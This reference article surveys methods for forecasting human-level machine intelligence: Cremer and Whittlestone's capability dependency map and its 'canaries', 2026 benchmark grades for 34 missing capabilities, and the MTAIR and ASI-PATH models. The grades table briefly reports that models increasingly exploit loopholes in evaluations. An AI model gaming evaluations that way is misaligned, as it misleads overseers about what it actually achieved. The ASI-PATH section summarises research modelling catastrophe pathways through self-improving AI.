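- **Abstraction.** Do neural networks form abstract representations effectively?
- **Generalisation.** Does their ability to generalise justify optimism about deep learning?
- **Causal models.** Does HLMI need compact models of cause and effect, and can deep learning build them?
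- **Planning.** Will long-term planning emerge if the training environment is complex enough?
- **Intervention.** Must a system learn by acting in a real environment, and can deep learning support this?

*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) returns to these disagreements when it asks whether deep learning is enough for further breakthroughs.

Optimists were impressed by how well networks handled test data they had not seen in training. They expected more data and computing power to bring new skills, perhaps including reasoning and planning. They also thought researchers might already have found all the fundamental ideas. Pessimists thought important insights were still missing. They considered past successes weak evidence about the future, since deep learning might have solved the easiest problems first. The two groups also disagreed about the list itself,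 because optimists regarded certain limitations as irrelevant to intelligence.

The two groups would also draw different arrows. An optimist could see computing power as a common cause of flexible memory and continual learning, while a pessimist would see two separate scientific problems, where solving memory could well help with continual learning. Cremer and Whittlestone's map has no node for computing power, so it fits the pessimists' view better, although the 25 experts were divided.

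### Fuzzy cognitive maps

The 2020 version presents the map as a fuzzy cognitive map, a type of causal graph that Bart Kosko introduced in 1986. Each node has a value between 0 and 1 for the extent to which the capability is present, so flexible memory can have a value of 0.3. Each arrow can have a weight for the strength of its effect. When one node's value changes, the change spreads along the arrows to the nodes that depend on it.

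The following example is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from Cremer and Whittlestone. Suppose abstract representations stand at 0.4, flexible memory at 0.3 and continual learning at 0.2. The arrow from representations to memory has a weight of 0.6, and the arrow from memory to continual learning has a weight of 0.5. One simple rule for an arrow from A to B is

new value of B = old value of B + weight × change in A.

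A research advance now raises representations from 0.4 to 0.8, a change of 0.4. The effect spreads in two steps:

flexible memory = 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.54

continual learning = 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.32

The second step uses the change in memory, which is 0.24. The effect weakens as it travels because both weights are below 1.

Weights could change which nodes count as canaries. Suppose one node has five outgoing arrows with a weight of 0.1 each, and another has two with a weight of 0.8 each. The first node ranks higher by number of arrows. But raising it from 0 to 1 would add a total of only 0.5 to the values of the nodes directly after it, while the same increase in the second would add 1.6.

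Cremer and Whittlestone set no weights and made no such calculation. They explain that the experts had described the limitations too abstractly for numbers to be much use, and left the weights for future work with experts. In 2021 they no longer mentioned fuzzy maps and warned that numbers can give a false sense of certainty on very broad questions. Fuzzy maps would also need a different rule for AND gates, because a simple rule like the one above adds up the effects of different arrows, so rapid progress on one input can compensate for no progress on another.

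### The arrows around flexible memory

Cremer and Whittlestone explain in detail only the arrows around flexible memory. One arrow leads into it and five lead out.

| Label | Arrow | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| a | Abstract representations → flexible memory | Raw input is too large to store as it is, so memory needs a compressed, abstract form of it |
| B | Flexible memory → reinterpretation | To see old data in a new light, a system has to retrieve what it stored and alter it |
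| C | Flexible memory → learning from dynamic data | A system that learns from changing data must store earlier data, find it again and modify it |
| D | Flexible memory → navigating brittle environments | When rewards come long after actions, a system must remember both and keep revising its best guess about what works |
| E | Flexible memory → continual learning | The same as for C |
| F | Flexible memory → analogical reasoning | To compare two things in the abstract, a system must form and retrieve representations of what it observed earlier |

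According to most of these reasons, the later capability needs the earlier one. But Cremer and Whittlestone define the arrows more weakly, to mean that progress on one capability makes progress on the next more likely. The difference affects how useful flexible memory is as a warning sign. If continual learning requires flexible memory, then a lack of flexible memory is good evidence that continual learning is still some way off. The arrival of flexible memory would show only that one obstacle is gone. It would lead to continual learning only if the other requirements were already met or nearly met, and the table doesn't cover those.

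The number of arrows also depends on how finely the map divides the subject. Learning from a changing stream of data and learning continually are very similar, and the arrows to them are drawn for the same reason. If they were one node, flexible memory would have four outgoing arrows instead of five. Combining capabilities can also give a node more arrows. Cremer and Whittlestone combined representation, variable binding and disentanglement in one node, which has the outgoing arrows of all three.

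Researchers could test some of these arrows. The 2020 paper suggests measuring how much a system's performance in brittle environments improves when it has better memory structures. This would be a small version of the intervention test. If performance didn't improve, arrow D would look doubtful, at least for systems of that kind.

### Two canaries in 2020, three in 2021

The first version proposed two candidate canaries and the second proposed three.

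| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Symbol-like representations, flexible memory | The same two, plus positing unobservables |
| Selection rule | Most outgoing arrows | Most outgoing arrows, or a bottleneck |
| What flexible memory would unlock | Learning from dynamic data, continual learning, learning how to learn | Learning from dynamic data, continual learning, reinterpreting old data |

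Symbol-like representations are abstract and divide the world into separate parts. A system with them can represent the colour of a cup separately from its shape, and can apply "x is heavier than y" to any two objects. Cremer and Whittlestone thought these representations underpinned grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and the other canary, flexible memory.

Positing unobservables means using ideas, such as number or intention, that are not among the visible features of a scene. For example, a person who sees someone running towards a bus infers that the runner wants to catch it. On the map, concept formation leads to this ability, which leads to causal reasoning. Cremer and Whittlestone don't say whether they chose positing unobservables for its outgoing arrows or as a bottleneck. Readers can't easily check whether it is a bottleneck, because the map has no node for HLMI and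 so doesn't show whether every route to HLMI passes through this ability.

The experts supplied the nodes, but Cremer and Whittlestone drew all the arrows themselves, as they say in both versions. They describe the map as an illustration that is far from definitive, and in 2020 they called it one of many possible mappings. Their list of canaries grew within a year although the interviews stayed the same, which suggests that the choice of canaries depends heavily on who draws the map and which selection rule they use. The 2021 drawing also leaves out some of the 34 items, including conscious perception, and has a few nodes that aren't on the list, such as adversarial attacks (inputs designed to fool a network).

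### Uncertain arrows and divided experts

Cremer and Whittlestone expect any such map to contain mistakes. A poorly understood milestone probably consists of several smaller ones, and later research may reveal arrows that make an ordinary node a canary. They also cite the 2011 survey by Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, in which experts found many different relationships between AI milestones plausible.

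They reply that a varied group of experts can identify the relationships most of them accept, which are more likely to be sound, and that the map can mark the rest as uncertain. They also argue that even an imperfect map is better than the realistic alternative, in which governments either don't prepare or rely on individual scholars' guesses. This is plausible but still an assumption. Cremer and Whittlestone say that the only way to learn the method's accuracy is to try it and compare its predictions with later progress.

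Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that a larger and more varied group should notice more milestones but will find it harder to agree on a map. They propose mediated discussion, followed by a vote if discussion fails. They expect narrow questions about the near future to be easier to settle than questions about HLMI.

Voting on arrows one at a time can produce a map that few of the voters believe. Suppose three experts vote on an arrow from A to B and another from B to C. The first accepts both, the second accepts only A to B, and the third accepts only B to C. Each arrow passes by two votes to one, so the joint map shows a route from A to C that only one expert believes. This problem is especially likely on long routes, which forecasters need for early warning. A final vote on whole routes would reveal it, but the method doesn't include one.

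### False alarms and late warnings

A list of canaries can mistakenly include a capability that doesn't lead to further progress, which wastes money and attention, or omit one that leads to rapid change. Cremer and Whittlestone consider omission worse, so they suggest a low threshold for calling something a canary, even if that results in somewhat too much monitoring.

How low the threshold should be depends on what the canary is for. Some of the responses they propose are cheap, such as collecting new publications on a capability automatically or asking forecasters when it will arrive. If watching a capability costs 1 unit and missing a real warning costs 50, it is worth watching anything with more than a 2% chance of providing one. Other responses cost much more. Cremer and Whittlestone particularly recommend participatory technology assessments, in which citizens and specialists discuss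 how a technology should develop, and they note that public attention and funding for these are limited. A long list of canaries would also undermine their original aim. They had criticised existing projects for tracking AI progress without deciding which measures mattered most. (Conditional trees, a later method, rank indicators by how much each would change a forecast.)

The map's arrows have no dates or time lags. Flexible memory, for example, has five outgoing arrows, but they don't show whether the next capability will take ten weeks or ten years. Progress after a canary could be very rapid, and a correct warning is of little use if it comes too late, so Cremer and Whittlestone propose that later versions include timescales.

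Etzioni was more confident, writing that once a canary collapsed there would be ample time to design off-switches and decide what AI must not do. The LessWrong post objects that his canaries would be signs that human-level AI was already near, while preparing for it might take many years. It compares his position to waiting for a local outbreak before funding the agencies that prepare for pandemics. The criticism applies most strongly to canaries such as the AI doctor, which would need so many abilities that little might remain to be done before HLMI. Flexible memory and symbol-like representations come earlier on the map and should give more notice, but the arrows between them and HLMI also leave more room for error.

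### Whether the map would speed up AI

Cremer and Whittlestone raise the objection that a map of which capabilities unlock others is useful to anyone who wants to build HLMI. Their method brings experts together to identify the most important missing capabilities, which could improve the field's research plans and hasten the developments the method is supposed to give people time to discuss.

In 2020 Cremer and Whittlestone advised caution in identifying canaries and asked mapmakers to make researchers aware of the risks. In 2021 they added that the danger was no reason to abandon the method, because it had to be weighed against the benefit of discussing AI's effects in advance. They thought giving the wider public access to expert knowledge was likely to do much more good than harm.

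The risk is hard to remove because the selection rule favours capabilities that would advance many others, and these are also good places to invest in research. Cremer's separate paper recommends using the experts' disagreements to plan research that would overcome the limits of deep learning, and describes them as a road map for progress towards artificial intelligence. The published map probably accelerated very little, because its nodes are broad and researchers were already working on many of them. A more detailed and accurate map would give better warning, but it would also be more helpful to AI developers. Cremer and Whittlestone don't discuss keeping such a map confidential, which would reduce that danger but defeat their aim of informing the public.

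### Use of the method since 2021

Cremer and Whittlestone completed the first step of their method, the interviews, and carried out the other two by themselves. In 2020 they planned a full study with a broader range of experts, but the 2021 version again presents only illustrations. They republished that version in September 2024 as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, where they still write that future work must test the method in practice. Because the chapter is a reprint, it is little evidence of what other researchers may have done in the meantime. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* draws on Cremer's interviews to describe the debate about deep learning, but it does not have experts draw a map or choose canaries.

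## How the 34 missing capabilities stood in 2026

In 2020, Cremer and Whittlestone listed 34 capabilities that experts thought deep learning lacked. By autumn 2026, AI systems had clearly reached three of them: grammar, reading comprehension and mathematical reasoning. They had reached another nineteen in part or in a disputable sense. The remaining twelve have no grade because their definitions are too vague or the main tests of 2026 don't measure them.

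The grades are this reference's own. Cremer and Whittlestone set no pass marks, so the grades compare AI with the average adult, as in their definition of HLMI. Mathematics, learning in new environments and memory have the best evidence, and most of the other grades depend on the results used for these three.

### Mathematical reasoning

On the 2020 list, mathematical reasoning means developing and finding proofs and following a logical deduction. The best record of progress on hard problems comes from FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of 50 problems that the research institute Epoch AI released on 11 July 2025. An article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), describes how mathematicians, mostly professors and postdoctoral researchers, wrote the problems. Each spent several weeks on a small research project in their own field,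 then condensed the result into a question whose answer a computer could check. Epoch once wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

| Model | Version of the test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | Original | About 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Corrected | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Corrected | 90.2% |
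| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), September 2026 | Corrected | 97.6% |

GPT-5 Pro's score on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* means it solved six of the 48 problems that Epoch keeps private. The corrected test has fewer problems, and Astra's score on it is consistent with solving 40 of 41. Astra also solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, so AI models have now solved every problem at least once.

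Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, including those in the easier tiers. In Tier 4, Epoch repaired 12 problems and removed seven, so scores on the two versions are not strictly comparable. But faulty problems can't explain most of the rise, because 31 of the original 50 needed no repair and all the models together had solved only three problems at launch.

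OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which could favour its own models. Fable 5's 90.2% is reassuring because Anthropic has no such access.

AI systems can still reach a correct answer without fully proving it. 量子位 reports that the three early solutions relied on assumptions that were true but insufficiently justified. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that AI systems used to find numerical shortcuts, but that Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

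Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, provides better evidence about proofs. In August 2026, OpenAI announced results on ten sets of open problems, with Lean certificates. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's estimate that finding the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at its GPT-5.6 Sol prices. Zvi also points out that a Lean proof doesn't guarantee that a result is what was announced, since someone has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem.

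An OpenAI researcher said the company had tried other major problems without success. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that outsiders can't calculate a success rate from such an announcement because they don't know how many problems the company tried. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore fixed their list in advance, choosing 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. They gave each of five AI systems $300 per problem to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, without human help. Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

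Mathematicians had left all 68 problems open, and an average adult would be very unlikely to solve even one. Solving two leaves little doubt that AI has met the item on the 2020 list, but the low success rate limits what anyone should expect from AI in research mathematics.

### Learning in unfamiliar environments

Several capabilities on the list concern a system that has to work out for itself what to do in a new setting. They include active learning (self-directed exploration), efficient learning (needing little data) and navigating brittle environments (acting where rewards are unclear and slow to come). ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests all three to some extent. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal.

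The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each game, ten people play for the first time, and the second-best performance becomes the human baseline. An AI's score on a level is

min(1, (human actions / AI actions)²).

If the person needs 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. An AI can therefore solve a fair number of levels and still get a low total. The total isn't the percentage of games the AI has won.

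People solved all 135 environments, while the best model scored 0.37% when the benchmark launched. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports later scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and determines what the model can retain between moves.

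ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both harnesses. The standard one lets a model carry notes of its choice through an environment. The provider adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and compresses the earlier part of the conversation when it gets long. The table shows Astra's scores and the cost of each run at four levels of reasoning effort.

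| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Extra reasoning barely changes the score with the adapter, but with notes alone, going from medium to maximum effort adds 24 points, perhaps because a model that reasons harder writes better notes or can work out again what it has forgotten. Forgetting also raises the cost. At medium effort, the standard harness costs two and a half times as much and scores far lower.

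A comparison of models from different companies needs the same harness for all of them. For a dependency map, the higher of the two figures is more informative, because the map covers what AI systems can do and customers can use the adapter's features too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet similarly accepts general settings that are open to every customer as fair, but rules out a harness built for the benchmark. A hand-made harness had raised Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew, while the same model scored 0% on an unfamiliar game.

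It is unclear how far this skill extends beyond ARC's own games. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the model's ARC-AGI-3 result with its result on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where it improved much less on its predecessor, Opus 4.8. One game used common mechanics, and Opus 5 stated its hidden rules before making a move for that reason. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on data from the genre, although his test can't identify what Anthropic used. The same doubt applies to Astra's score, since Astra came later still.

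Whether a system learns efficiently also depends on whether its training is counted. Astra was efficient in its actions, using fewer than the median human player on 96% of levels. But that count excludes training, and a large language model trains on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. The experts in 2020 were describing the limits of deep learning as a whole, including training.

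Outside games, the evidence on long tasks was weaker. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported in February that leading systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. Newer models may have improved on this, but a high score in a game with a few dozen possible moves wouldn't show it, because real projects have more ways to go wrong and mistakes can take weeks to appear. All three capabilities therefore count as partly reached.

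### Memory and continual learning

A deployed language model normally has fixed weights, the numbers that training sets inside the network. Whatever it learns during use has to be kept somewhere else, and developers have several ways of doing this:

- **Context.** The model rereads the earlier conversation each time it answers, up to a maximum length.
- **Notes.** It writes down what seems important and sees the notes again later.
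- **Compaction.** When the context gets too long, the system replaces older material with a summary.
- **Retained reasoning.** The system keeps the model's private working from one step to the next.
- **Retrieval.** The model searches a collection of documents, or the web, and adds what it finds to its context. Epoch allowed web searches in its Tier 4 tests, for example.

OpenAI measured the effect of two of these in July 2026. Puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's poor performance on ARC-AGI-3, it looked at what the official harness let the model remember. According to IT之家's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), the model could see its past actions and brief notes, but the harness discarded the reasoning behind each action, so the model had to make sense of the game again after every move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

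OpenAI then ran the same model with retained reasoning and compaction. Its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. The 13.3% baseline is from OpenAI's own comparison; ARC Prize's official score for the model was 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. With the new settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

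This is partial progress towards flexible memory, but the ARC results cover storage and retrieval within one game. They don't show a model applying a lesson from one game to another a month later, which is closer to what the 2020 list requires.

Continual learning is harder to grade because its definition doesn't specify whether the network must learn or whether a model can rely on notes. A model with notes can keep learning, but it loses what it learned if someone deletes them. The most natural reading of the experts' complaint is that the network itself should keep learning.

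Developers can update the weights by training the model further, but new training tends to damage older skills (catastrophic forgetting). Each update also produces a slightly different model, which the developer would need to test again. The ARC results don't show whether companies can overcome these difficulties, because the weights stay the same in both harnesses. To test this directly, researchers could have a model play a hundred games in a row, erasing its notes and updating its weights after each, and measure whether it needs fewer actions in the later games without getting worse at anything else.

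The distinction matters to a forecaster only if notes and summaries have limits that learning in the weights would not. An assistant that keeps good records may be able to do a job for years without any change to its network. But some skills are hard to write down. A page of notes couldn't teach someone to ride a bicycle, and a model may have similar trouble recording a subtle sense of what works in a particular company or laboratory.

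### Grades for the full list

| Capabilities | Grade | Reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar; reading comprehension | Reached | Systems answer expert-level questions written in ordinary language | Bengio and colleagues |
| Mathematical reasoning | Reached | 97.6% on Tier 4, and formal proofs for two open Erdős problems | 量子位; Adamczewski and Bloom |
| Visual question answering | Partly | In February 2026, systems still struggled to count objects in an image | Bengio and colleagues |
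| Active learning; efficient learning; generating valuation functions | Partly | Astra explores new games, infers their goals and needs few actions, but these are small, turn-based games | ARC Prize |
| Navigating brittle environments | Partly | Strong in games, weaker at recovering from errors in long workflows | ARC Prize; Bengio and colleagues |
| Causal reasoning; positing unobservables; theorising and hypothesising; cross-domain generalisation | Disputed | Opus 5 inferred hidden rules in a familiar kind of game but did worse with an unfamiliar combination | The Decoder |
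| Analogical reasoning | Partly | Opus 5 scores 97.5% and 90.4% on the two earlier ARC tests, which use one kind of puzzle | The Decoder |
| Representation; variable binding; disentanglement; concept formation | Disputed | Astra writes rules in symbols, which leaves open how the network represents them | ARC Prize |
| Flexible memory; reinterpretation; learning from dynamic data; continual learning | Partly or disputed | Stored reasoning and summaries help within a game, while the weights stay fixed | OpenAI |
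| Metric identification | Partly | Models more often exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a high score may not mean the task was done as intended | Bengio and colleagues |
| Common sense; conscious perception; context-sensitive decision making; meta-learning; scalability; learning in simulation | Too vague | The definitions give no point at which the capability is present | Cremer and Whittlestone |
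| Object permanence; uncertainty estimation; hierarchical decomposition; architecture search; learning from inaccessible data; interpretability | No grade | The definitions allow a test, but FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 don't supply one | Cremer and Whittlestone |

Some of the grades rest on weaker evidence than others. Reading comprehension on the 2020 list includes following themes and the relations between characters in a long story, which expert-level science questions don't test. The grade also reflects the everyday use of chatbots to summarise and discuss long texts. People now routinely ask chatbots about photographs too, but that isn't enough to pass visual question answering, because in February 2026 leading systems couldn't reliably count the chairs in a picture, as an average adult can.

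Some items can't be graded at all. One is common sense, which the list defines as a set of background beliefs or assumptions that are useful across domains and tasks. Current systems have many of these and still make mistakes that no child would make, but the definition doesn't specify how many beliefs are enough or which mistakes would disqualify a system. Conscious perception can't be graded from behaviour, because a machine could describe the world perfectly well from a first-person perspective without having any experience of it.

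A stricter grader who counted only what a network does without outside storage would mark continual learning as missing and flexible memory as barely begun. A more generous grader who accepted performance in games could move active learning and several other capabilities into the top group. Both would still mark the same three capabilities as reached.

### Did anything arrive out of order?

The grades are a rough test of the map's arrows. One arrow leads from symbol-like representations (abstract and separable ones) to mathematical reasoning. Mathematical reasoning has clearly arrived, but whether the representations have is disputed, so the outcome can be read in two ways.

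On one reading, large networks acquired the representations in training, without anyone building them in. Astra described game mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them. Opus 5 translated puzzles into algebra and came up with equations for reflections on its own. If Pantone is right that Astra solved his problem much as he would have, that also suggests abstract reasoning. On this reading, the arrow holds, and the experts were wrong only in thinking deep learning would need something extra.

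On the other reading, the networks came to do mathematics in a different way. For example, the numerical shortcuts that Pantone had seen can let a model find the right number without representing the structure behind it. The Witness result is harder to reconcile with the first reading. A system with separable representations should be able to take familiar rules apart and recombine them in new ways, but Opus 5 did this worse than its predecessor.

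A possibility between these two is that the system as a whole has symbol-like representations, even if the network doesn't. Algebra and Lean already consist of discrete symbols with fixed meanings, so a model that writes out its working can do on the page much of what the experts expected the network to do internally, just as people use paper for long division.

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a network, could distinguish between these accounts. FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 record only outward behaviour, which isn't enough to tell them apart. Suppose a model is told that a crate is heavier than a barrel and has to say which would sink a raft. If the network binds objects to roles, researchers should be able to find the internal pattern that marks the crate as heavier, move it to the barrel and see the answer change. The same operation should work for a piano and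 a chair. If the network relies on a collection of shortcuts, the intervention will probably work for some pairs and fail for others. Either result would be better evidence than another high score, though it would apply only to the model and task examined.

Analogical reasoning more clearly arrived out of order. On the map, it depends on flexible memory to retrieve earlier observations. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% on both earlier ARC tests, where a solver works out a pattern from a few examples and applies it to a new one. Those puzzles show all their examples at once, so the model has nothing to retrieve. On ARC-AGI-3, it scored 7.8% in a harness that kept discarding its reasoning.

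One could defend the arrow by arguing that the ARC puzzles test only a narrow form of analogy. Under the 2020 definition, a system must notice abstract similarities across domains, for example between the spread of a rumour and the spread of a disease, and to do so it may well need to recall something it learned long before. Calling the context a kind of memory is a weaker defence, because language models already had a context when Cremer held her interviews, and the experts still considered flexible memory to be missing.

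The arrow from flexible memory to continual learning hasn't had a test of this kind, because neither capability has clearly arrived.

### Why the arrows are hard to refute

Cremer and Whittlestone's arrows mean that one capability makes another "more likely", not that it is necessary, so these cases don't refute the arrows. A single counterexample is only weak evidence against a claim about likelihood.

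An invented example shows how little. Suppose that, if the arrow from representations to mathematics is real, AI has a 60% chance of mastering mathematics by 2026 with the representations and a 30% chance without them. If the arrow isn't real, the chance is 45% in both cases. Someone who starts out 50% confident in the arrow now learns that mathematics arrived without the representations. Their confidence should become

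0.5 × 0.30 / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.45) = 0.40.

If this person had learned that the representations were there all along, the same calculation with 0.60 in place of 0.30 would give 0.57. Settling the dispute over what goes on inside the networks would therefore move their confidence to either 40% or 57%. If the arrow meant necessity, mathematics without the representations would reduce that confidence to zero.

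More cases would help, but AI has only one history, and the leading models resemble each other too closely to count as independent trials. Growing computing power may also be a cause of both capabilities.

OpenAI's experiment comes close to the intervention Cremer and Whittlestone suggested for testing the arrow from flexible memory to brittle environments. OpenAI changed what GPT-5.6 Sol could remember without changing the model itself, and the score nearly tripled. The company had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize found a similar effect in its own runs with Astra, where the adapter raised the result at maximum effort from 62.7% to 98.6%. Extra computation is unlikely to explain the gains, since GPT-5.6 Sol produced much less output and the Astra runs cost less.

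This arrow is therefore the best supported on the map, at least for memory within a single game. Even with better memory, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3%, so most of the remaining gap to Astra's score must have come from the model.

Memory is unusually easy to test in this way because much of it sits outside the network, where engineers can switch it on and off. To test the arrows involving concept formation and abstract representation, researchers would have to alter the network itself, and they could not be sure they had changed only one capability.

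## The MTAIR model of several paths to high-level machine intelligence

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) built a map that, unlike Cremer and Whittlestone's, includes dates and marks which inputs a capability needs together and which are alternatives. Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led the team, which began describing its work in July 2021 in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, a series of eight online posts. The full model runs from early inputs, such as the price of chips, to ways in which advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. This section covers the part that estimates when HLMI will arrive and by which of seven paths.

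The team built the model in Analytica, a program for drawing diagrams whose nodes can hold formulas and probabilities. They started from a 2019 diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah that laid out the main disagreements about AI risk, which is why many of the nodes are disputed hypotheses rather than capabilities. An arrow from A to B means information about A changes the estimate of B. The team point out that A need not cause B, so an arrow doesn't imply that holding A back would delay B.

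To get a forecast, a user gives every uncertain node a probability or a range. The software picks a value for each at random, works out when HLMI would arrive, and repeats the process many times. If HLMI arrives by 2040 in 30% of the runs, the model's probability of HLMI by 2040 is 30%.

### ASI-PATH, a fault tree from 2016

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, had already drawn a map with AND and OR gates, called ASI-PATH. It is a fault tree, a type of diagram that engineers use to study accidents, including those at nuclear power plants. The accident goes at the top, and each layer shows what could cause the layer above it. In ASI-PATH, the accident is a catastrophe caused by AI far more intelligent than people.

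One branch covers the creation of a "seed AI", which can improve itself repeatedly. Developers could create one by emulating a brain, by inventing a new design or in some other way, so the model combines these options with an OR gate. The emulation option is an AND gate with the same three inputs as Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap: scanning, interpretation and simulation.

The structure of a map can matter more than the numbers on it. For some safety measures, Barrett and Baum didn't know whether all of them had to fail to cause a disaster or whether one failure was enough, so they drew a gate labelled "AND/OR?" and suggested giving each reading a probability. Suppose two measures fail independently, with probabilities of 10% and 20%. The chance of disaster is 2% if both have to fail and 28% if one failure is enough. Someone who finds the two readings equally likely should put the chance of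 disaster at 15%.

Barrett and Baum attached no numbers to ASI-PATH because they considered many of them too uncertain to estimate without much more research. They hoped ASI-PATH would help people choose which earlier events to monitor. But without dates, the tree can't show which route is likely to come first or how much warning people would have.

### How much compute a project could buy

MTAIR's calculation of dates begins with hardware:

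compute available in year *t* = budget in year *t* / price of compute in year *t*.

The price of computing falls as chips improve. The team assume that the trend of packing more transistors onto flat silicon chips will continue until an uncertain date. After that, new kinds of chip may keep prices falling at a different rate, with some chance each year that improvement stops for good. Physics also limits how far the price can fall, because erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, although reversible computing might avoid this limit.

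The budget starts at the cost of the most expensive AI project up to 2021. It keeps rising at the recent rapid pace for an uncertain number of years, then grows with the world economy. A race between companies would raise it to the scale of technology firms' entire research budgets. A large government project would raise it to about 1% of the richest country's GDP, which the team compare to the Apollo and Manhattan projects. Levin and Maas estimate that those projects peaked nearer 0.4%, but this difference matters little in a model whose other quantities are uncertain by factors of thousands.

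### How much compute HLMI might need

No one has trained an HLMI, so the team estimates the compute required by comparison with other things. It uses five of these estimates, called anchors. The team took four, with small changes, from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy and added a fifth based on test scores.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|
| Human lifetime | The computation a brain performs from birth to adulthood |
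| Neural network | Training a network that uses about as much computation as a brain |
| Human genome | Training a network with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes |
| Evolution | The computation in all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons, plus the computation needed to simulate their surroundings |
| Test scores | The compute at which present trends on tests would reach human level |

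The lifetime anchor is the easiest to calculate. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, a figure assumed only for this example, it performs about 6 × 10^23 operations over 18 years (5.7 × 10^8 seconds). A newborn already benefits from evolution, so the team multiply the result by a factor to account for this. A factor of 1,000 would give 6 × 10^26 operations.

The genome and neural network anchors multiply the number of examples a network needs by the compute spent on each example. Compute per example depends on the effective horizon length, which is how long the system must act before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it. An example with a horizon of a year takes about 30 million times as much compute as one with a horizon of a second. Some researchers doubt that training compute rises in proportion to the length of the task. The MTAIR posts give the example that a person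 who can write ten pages of a book probably has most of the abilities needed to write a thousand. If compute rises more slowly than task length, the estimates from these two anchors and the one based on test scores could all be much lower.

For evolution, the team multiply the estimated computation by a factor for luck and divide it by a factor for human ingenuity. Intelligence may have evolved on Earth only through a rare accident, in which case repeating the process could take far more computation than it took here. But engineers could reduce the computation by using smaller populations, selecting directly for intelligence and stopping each creature's test long before the end of its natural life.

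### The deep-learning path

The deep-learning path covers methods like today's: large networks that start with little built-in knowledge and learn by many small adjustments. It takes five steps to calculate when this path reaches HLMI:

1. Combine the five anchors into one estimate of the compute that 2021 methods would need. The weights depend on other hypotheses. For example, evidence that the brain has a simple design raises the weight of the lifetime anchor.
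2. Reduce that estimate for algorithmic progress. The past trend continues either with time or with growth in compute, depending on whether better hardware is the main cause of better algorithms. A race, or help from AI systems that fall short of HLMI, makes the progress faster.
3. Find the first year in which a project could buy enough compute.
4. Separately, estimate when developers will have data of the right amount, quality and kind.
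5. Take the later of the two dates.

Suppose reaching HLMI with 2021 methods would take 10^30 operations, and by 2031 better algorithms have cut this a hundredfold to 10^28. If a dollar then buys 10^18 operations, a project with $10 billion has enough compute. But if suitable data isn't available until 2036, the path reaches HLMI in 2036, and cheaper chips in 2031 wouldn't make that date earlier.

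People with very different expectations can enter their views in this module. Someone who expects HLMI soon after networks match the brain's computation would give most weight to the lifetime anchor and assume that suitable data is easy to find. A sceptic can hold that the data won't exist, that training gets stuck in ways evolution didn't, or that evolution was extraordinarily lucky. Each of these views implies that HLMI will arrive late or never, but different evidence would change the sceptic's mind in each case.

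### The hard paths hypothesis

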